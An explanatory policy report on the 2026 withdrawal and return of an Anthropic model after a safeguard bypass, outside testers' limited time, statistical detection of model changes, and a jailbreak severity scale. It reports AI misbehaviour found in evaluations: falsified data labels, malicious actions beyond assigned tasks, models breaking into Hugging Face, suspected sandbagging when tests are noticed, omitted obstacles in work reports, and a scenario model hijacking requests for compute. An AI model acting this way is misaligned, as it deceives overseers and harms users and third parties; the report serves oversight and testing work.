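Contracts can also give the developer a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back too soon. If it has promised that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it is allowed less than nine hours of downtime a year, so a one-day shutdown would break the promise and might lead to claims for refunds. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions for emergencies into these contracts. They also worry that customers will leave for less careful competitors, which could make a company reluctant to act in the first place.

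Some failures develop too fast for people to meet and decide on a response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. A developer could automatically restrict a model when too many of its answers go wrong, but if the trigger were too sensitive, false alarms would cut off customers.

A company could also let more people order a shutdown. Toyota, for instance, let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord. In the paper's last scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 am to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, and by 5 am the security team has concluded that there has been a hack but doesn't know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the company's written plan and shuts the model down. The team discovers only afterwards that the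 model was responsible.

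## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn and brought back?

Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 within hours of a US government order on 12 June 2026 and restored access 19 days later. In that time, the company trained a new safety classifier, government researchers tested it, and the two sides negotiated almost daily. The published dates don't show how much of the delay each caused.

### The shutdown

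In April, Anthropic shared Mythos, the first model in Fable 5's family, with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5, launched on 9 June, was the first version for the general public. By then the company was in a dispute with the Defense Department over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models, and the department had declared it a supply-chain risk.

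Then the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

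The order did not cover US citizens, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can normally edit its access rules in hours, but Anthropic lacked the information it needed to block only the users the order covered.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It also had to cut off access to the copies on other companies' platforms. Amazon told customers on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a status notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept running.

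### The return

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. He listed them in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

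On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the next day. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod also had it running on Amazon's platform on 1 July, as described in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic gave no date for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, promising only to restore access "as quickly as possible".

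Some people who had used Mythos 5 did not regain access when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government before expanding access to more American and foreign partners.

### Where the 19 days went

The stages of this case overlapped, so adding up their lengths would count some days twice.

| Work | Earliest date | Latest date | What remains unknown |
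|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 12 June, 5:21 pm | The same night | When the last user lost access |
| Negotiation | 12 June | 30 June | When the two sides agreed on terms |
| Building the new classifier | Probably 12 June or later | 30 June | When work started and finished |
| Government testing | Not published | 30 June | How long it took, and whether engineers had to revise the classifier afterwards |
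| Restoring Fable 5 | 30 June | 1 July on Anthropic's service and Amazon's | When Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed |

Negotiation is the only work that clearly continued through most of the period. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that its technical staff had met officials virtually every day since the order. These meetings covered the technical evidence as well as the terms, so negotiation can't be cleanly separated from testing.

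If Anthropic started work on the new classifier when the order arrived, building and testing it took at most 18 days. The later biology revision took several weeks, but it was meant to reduce false alarms. In June, engineers had to block one known technique and could accept more false alarms, which is usually quicker than reducing them.

The return of Mythos 5 also suggests that the classifier was not the only thing delaying access. Mythos 5 runs without Fable 5's classifiers, so its users probably spent two weeks waiting for a decision rather than for the classifier. The dates fit equally well whether Anthropic had Fable 5's classifier ready after three days and then waited for approval, or finished it on 29 June.

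### What the new classifier does

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it did not say how many attempts it tested. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the extra false alarms in routine coding and debugging. In launch week, before the new classifier existed, AWS was already warning customers that Fable 5's refusal rates were "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models.

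In early July Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block. It sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing exploits or breaking into a client's network to test its defences. Professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
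- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow much of this but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and fixing known flaws. The classifiers are not meant to block this at all.

Anthropic called the reported technique a borderline case that unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. To close this gap, which it considered minor, the company accepted more false alarms, some of them on debugging work that it wants the model to do. Spencer Fane advises businesses to specify in their contracts whether stricter filters that a government demands count as a material change to the service.

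Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not publish the researchers' results or say when they ran the tests.

### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, Bloomberg reported. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass by the time the order arrived.

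Officials gave further reasons outside the letter. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an anonymous official who said Commerce acted after another company claimed to have got past the safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. The administration later complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Semafor reported another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

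These concerns need different remedies. A classifier can block a bypass, but it can't protect government computers or remove a partner from a list. The anonymous official expected the government's own systems to take a few weeks to be ready. If officials were waiting for that, a faster fix from Anthropic would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked whether a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

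Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. If the company relayed that view accurately, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that were running when Lutnick restricted the model. One possible explanation is that strong safeguards can still have a weak spot. Another is that CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the shutdown.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received its approval. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Both spoke anonymously, and they may have been describing different agencies or moments.

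### Was the shutdown justified?

Anthropic objected on technical grounds that withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so no government order could remove every copy. Anthropic also argued that a standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

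More than 80 security professionals, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, agreed and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the bypass minor at most, but acknowledged having very limited knowledge of the details.

The government also has a reasonable case. Anthropic's comparison covers only one technique, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than every other model and all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials who had just learned of one way past the safeguards could not know that the next would be equally harmless. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, concluded that the government's finding of a risk from foreign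 military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of what the bypass unlocked, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The government did not publish technical evidence with its order. Officials may have known something they could not share, but outsiders cannot assess that possibility.

The legal basis is weaker than the factual one. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But a letter that covered every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown also questions whether using a model over the internet is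 an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to extend Commerce's powers to remote access was still before Congress.

Commerce could move so fast partly because it used an is-informed letter. Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The order went through no review between agencies. Anthropic also had no chance to answer the evidence first, which was its other main objection. The company says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

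An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to overturn the order. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

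### What Anthropic promised

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to meet these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

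Anthropic described its side in more detail:

- **Early access.** When a model is a material advance in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
- **Information.** The company will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently.
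- **Research.** It will set up teams for joint work on AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standards.** It will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

The second promise could slow future fixes, even urgent ones, if Anthropic waits for the government's tests before giving users a new safeguard, because the tests would add a stage that the company can't shorten by itself. Anthropic did not say whether it would wait. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also creating a team to monitor reports around the clock.

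Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses so that it could find them earlier. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme as unusually open because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so someone who finds a way to extract biological weapons advice has to report it through another channel.

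These commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its best models were under government control. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate.

### A scale for the severity of bypasses

The dispute arose partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic outlined the scale on 30 June and soon published a fuller draft, which Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reported on 3 July.

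Under the draft, assessors score a bypass on four criteria: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone can find out about it. They add up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). They may raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

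Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a critical bypass is 64 times as serious as a low one at level 1.

The first question matters most, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, and the scoring stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

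By Anthropic's account of its tests, the bypass that led to the shutdown would probably also score zero. The scale therefore favors the company's position on the central question of the dispute, which was whether it matters that weaker models can do the same. An official who mainly fears that foreign intelligence services will get access to the underlying model would want to measure something else. Because the baseline moves, if a careless developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, similar bypasses of everyone else's models will score as less serious, even though the world has become more dangerous.

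Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a very similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes its four components, which assessors score from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
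| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, and it now limits how far the other components can raise or lower the rating. The Forum says that a bypass with a score of zero is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should still handle it under their usual policies. It invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the scale before then.

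## Can outside testers keep up with new versions?

Outside testers can't study every new version thoroughly before the public gets it. Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each replaced their leading public model about every 11 weeks, and some testers get only a few days with a new one. After a release, outsiders can cheaply detect a change that affects most of a model's answers, but a change confined to one narrow subject is much harder to find.

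### How often new versions appear

The table follows the leading general-purpose model that each company offered to the public. The dates come from company announcements, except the one for Claude Fable 5.1, which comes from 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026).

| Company | Model | Public release | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
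| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 266, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 124, with Opus 4.8 in between |
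| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

OpenAI averaged 78 days between releases and Anthropic 77, including the models that came out during the two long gaps. The true averages may be shorter, because either company may have released other models in those gaps.

Most of these releases could be either new base models or revisions of old ones, and the companies seldom say which. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of new pretraining. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it on advances in pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, mentions changes to the pretraining data.

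GPT-6.2 Astra may be a revision of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released it 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 and saying it hoped to train the same base model further. If GPT-6.2 came from that work, OpenAI took about seven weeks to retrain, test and release a model that had failed its checks.

A model can also change without getting a new name, as GPT-4o did five times in about a year. In its tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. These scores can therefore differ from those in the older models' own system cards.

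Testers who cover several companies have even less time per model. If three developers each release a model every 77 days, a new one arrives about every 26 days. A group that needs six weeks to study each model thoroughly would always have one or two studies under way. If it started each study on release day, it would finish more than halfway to that developer's next release.

Releases are also unevenly spaced. Anthropic and OpenAI launched their November models eight days apart, and Zvi lists two new Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon, in the same weekly roundup. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google had both overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some measures before OpenAI replaced it. This competition gives each company a reason to shorten its tests.

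### How long companies use models before releasing them

Release dates don't show when a company starts using a model itself. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos from February to June 2026. If so, Anthropic had the model for 101 to 128 days before the public release on 9 June, depending on when in February that period began.

Public documents support the second half of that period. Forrest, in *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, dates the system card for Claude Mythos to 7 April, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, confirms that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release. The only evidence for February is the company's own account. "Held" is also a little too strong, because selected partners could use Mythos from April. Fable 5, which the public received in June, may have had different weights from the model Anthropic's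 staff were using in February.

Companies use new models for serious work during this time. Before Fable 5.2 was released, Anthropic's engineers used it for software migrations they considered otherwise infeasible, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some outside partners also had early access, if Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* is right.

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has tested it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during OpenAI's safety tests of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued afterwards that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

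According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a new Astra model now has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI carries out the evaluation itself, so it doesn't give outside testers any more time.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took another approach on 5 November, when it published an assessment of how much Anthropic's internal models speed up the company's research. According to Denar.mk, it estimated that they roughly double the pace, with large uncertainties. Four days later Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, its first release since the assessment, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reports. An assessment of how a company works probably stays useful for longer than a report on one model's test scores, which could have been out of date within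 the week.

### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given evaluators six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but now gave them days to test new models, sometimes less than a week. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. OpenAI defended its approach by pointing to automated tests and to tests of nearly final models.

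Six months of testing for every version would no longer fit the release schedule, because with a release every 11 weeks, two successors would be out before tests of the first model had finished. OpenAI is also right that automation can reduce the wait. But the same report includes a more serious complaint from researchers at OpenAI, who said the company had stopped testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

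The problem had spread by July 2026, when some testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks to test a model. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so they run out of requests as well as time. Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. To build it, he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

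Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes harsh findings or demands another week may not be invited back. The companies' safety policies offer little protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve policies, nine of which address when or how often to evaluate a model, but a company can test on schedule and still give outsiders only three days.

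Apollo Research had exactly that long with GPT-6 Astra. The system card gives unusual detail on what it and two other outside groups did:

| Tester | What it tested | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six settings | Three days with a nearly final version, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | In one task the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
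| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Attacks on targets outside the assigned task | Other AI models simulated the internet and every tool | Malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access |
| Irregular, a security company | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Isolated computers without internet access | 86 of 226 challenges solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

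In three days, Apollo ran the model 10,000 times on the task with the data labels, and another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need 2,500 hours to read all 30,000. Short windows therefore mostly reduce the time people have to design a test for this particular model, read what it did, and follow up when something looks odd.

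Apollo considers the low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence in either direction, because it had so little time and because a model may behave better when its reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Such reasoning appeared in 41% of the tested model's samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. For GPT-5.5, the figure at the first setting was 28%.

Testers also kept working after the launch. On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI reported that the model had completed simulated attacks of this kind in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The system card's figure works out to 12%. The two figures may come from different scenarios or ways of counting, but anyone who decided to use the model in its first three weeks had only the lower one.

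Outside testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that AISI placed the model at the frontier in cybersecurity, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, Sequitur Research found large gains, SecureBio found gains and losses, and OpenAI's own basic tests showed a slight decline. Zvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back, but different test questions could explain the results equally well. Separating these explanations would take further experiments, and the model was already on sale. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released it in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and the API on the same day.

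### What testers miss when they test a different version

A test result applies to the weights, safeguards and settings that the tester used. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the result applies to a model that the public never received.

The late changes are often about safety. While preparing GPT-6.2, OpenAI noticed that its models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Anyone who had measured refusals before that adjustment would have to measure them again. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was similar to this. A tester with an early checkpoint could not have known whether the final version would have this problem.

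Repeating a few tests on the final version is a precaution that takes little effort. If a tester runs an early checkpoint 300 times and sees no sabotage, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If further training raises the rate to 2%, how many runs of the final version does the tester need to notice the increase?

**chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ**

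If a problem appears in 2% of runs, 149 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An automated test could complete those runs in an afternoon. It would catch only problems the tester already knew to look for, but running it is better than assuming nothing has changed.

Safeguards also complicate testing, because tests with and without them measure different things. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. This measures what the model can and will do by itself, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the classifiers, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer can get from the model.

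Outsiders also cannot multiply the two results to get the complete product's failure rate, because the two failures may not be independent. If a model helps with 40% of harmful requests and its classifier misses 2%, multiplying gives 0.8%. But an attacker who disguises a request as schoolwork may fool both the model and the classifier, and the true figure could then be much higher. Testers can find it only by attacking the complete product, including the classifier version that will ship. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice in the model's first two months, so even a test of the complete product soon goes out of date.

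Outside testers also can't fully track changes between models if they can see the reasoning of only some versions. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare mentions of possibly being tested in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning with those in the older GPT-5.5's.

Even developers sometimes make mistakes when testing their own models. On 22 September, 19 days after launch, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. It had already rewritten parts of the alignment section on 9 September.

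### How to detect a change after release

An outsider who can't inspect the weights can still compare a model's answers before and after a suspected change. Comparing one old answer with one new one is useless, since the model draws its words at random and gives different answers to the same question anyway. The tester has to compare two whole samples:

1. **Collect a reference sample.** The tester sends a fixed set of prompts several times each and saves the answers. For an open-weight model, the tester can produce this sample by running the published weights.
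2. **Collect a new sample.** Later, the tester sends the same prompts with the same settings.
3. **Measure similarity.** A program compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, for example by counting the positions where both have the same character.
4. **Calculate the difference.** If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one.
5. **Shuffle.** The program mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the difference again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.
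6. **Decide.** If only 12 of the 1,000 random splits give a difference as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a result about 1.2% of the time. The tester concludes that something has probably changed.

The fourth step uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is:

**difference = similarity within old answers + similarity within new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new**

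Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are not. The old version answers blue 60% of the time, red 30% and green 10%. The new version swaps the rates for blue and red. Two old answers match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, as do two new ones. An old answer matches a new one with probability 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.37. The difference between the versions is 0.46 + 0.46 − (2 × 0.37) = 0.18. If both versions gave each answer at the same rate, it would be zero, apart from random variation.

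The threshold in the last step needs care if the tester checks often. A daily test with a 5% threshold produces about 18 false alarms a year. A threshold of 0.1% produces about one every three years but misses more small changes.

Such tests are fairly cheap. Suppose a tester sends 25 prompts ten times each, and each time the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, the sample costs about $20.

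### What such tests have found

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to companies that sell access to open-weight models. A seller can save money by serving a compressed version under the original name, and customers have no direct way to check. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected an altered model 77.4% of the time in the median case. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

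Compression, a software bug or an additional instruction can all change the answers, so the eleven companies weren't necessarily cheating. The test doesn't show what caused the change or whether the answers got worse.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only tests have trouble detecting subtle compression and sellers who substitute another model for only some requests. A seller may also avoid detection by recognising well-known benchmark questions and sending those to the genuine model.

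Partial substitution is hard to detect because, under the formula, sending a share *a* of requests to another model shrinks the difference to *a*² times its full size. With 10% of requests redirected, the difference in the colour example falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. The tester then needs roughly 100 times as many answers to find it, which raises the cost of the test from $20 to about $2,000.

An accidental fault can be just as hard to find. When Anthropic misdirected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in August 2025, an outsider sampling requests at random would have needed about 15,600 times as many answers to detect the fault as to detect a complete switch. In the worst hour, when the share reached 16%, 39 times as many would have been enough, but the tester would have had to collect them within that hour.

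Testers can do much better if the service reveals the probabilities the model assigns to possible output tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) asked for only one token of output and compared the average probabilities over time. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many services hide these probabilities, so Cai and colleagues also consider special hardware that can prove which model it is running. This would need the provider's cooperation.

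Closed models pose a more basic problem, because outsiders have no published weights to compare them with. They can only compare a model's current outputs with earlier ones, and only if someone saved a sample before the change. They also have to test each product separately. A change to the system prompt in the Claude apps, for example, wouldn't show up in a test of the API.

### Fable 5's hidden restrictions

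Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction that users couldn't see. If the system detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it deliberately made the answer less useful. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found the policy in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. The restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, came with a notice.

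Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic, and said it avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. Secrecy has an advantage here because a user who sees a block can rephrase the request until it gets through, but may believe a mediocre answer.

Honest users may believe it too, and a researcher could waste days on bad advice. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. By the day after launch, the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined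 the classifiers.

The restriction could also have misled safety testers. One of the main questions about a new model is how much it could speed up AI research. A tester who investigated this using the public version of Fable 5 would have asked the kind of question that led to weaker answers, and might have underestimated the model's capability.

A general test of the model's answers would almost certainly have missed the restriction. A tester who sent 1,000 prompts typical of ordinary traffic would have had a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and would have needed about 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Even then, one or two weakened answers among 10,000 would have been too few to distinguish from random variation.

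A tester who suspected the right subject would have needed far fewer problems. If the full model solved 70% of a set of AI-development problems and the weakened one solved 50%, testing each on 100 problems would be enough to show that the gap was probably not due to chance. But outsiders had no full version to compare with, and saving answers from the first day wouldn't have helped because Anthropic had built in the restriction before launch.

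The best substitute might have been an older model. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8. If that lead had disappeared only on AI-development tasks, a tester would have had reason to ask Anthropic why, but not proof, since new models seldom improve equally at everything.

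## Which changes trigger legal duties, and how soon?

Releasing a retrained model can trigger a duty to write or update a safety report, which the developer must usually finish by launch day. Editing a system prompt or retraining a classifier rarely does, unless the change makes the model considerably more dangerous. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days, and companies have often undone faulty changes in less time.

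As of early December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. Laws much like California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

### Which models the laws cover

All these laws single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale.

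Post-training compute counts towards the total, so it can push a model over a threshold. By the training-time formula, pretraining DeepSeek-V4 took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold and about a tenth of the states'. Post-training would only need to add about 3% to put the model over the EU's threshold. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training V3.2 as for pretraining it, so V4 is probably over the EU's threshold.

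The states reserve most of their duties for "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

### When the EU treats an update as the same model

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. However the provider changes the model afterwards, before or after launch, it still counts as the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's courts can settle what the AI Act means, but companies can use them to predict how the Commission will apply it.

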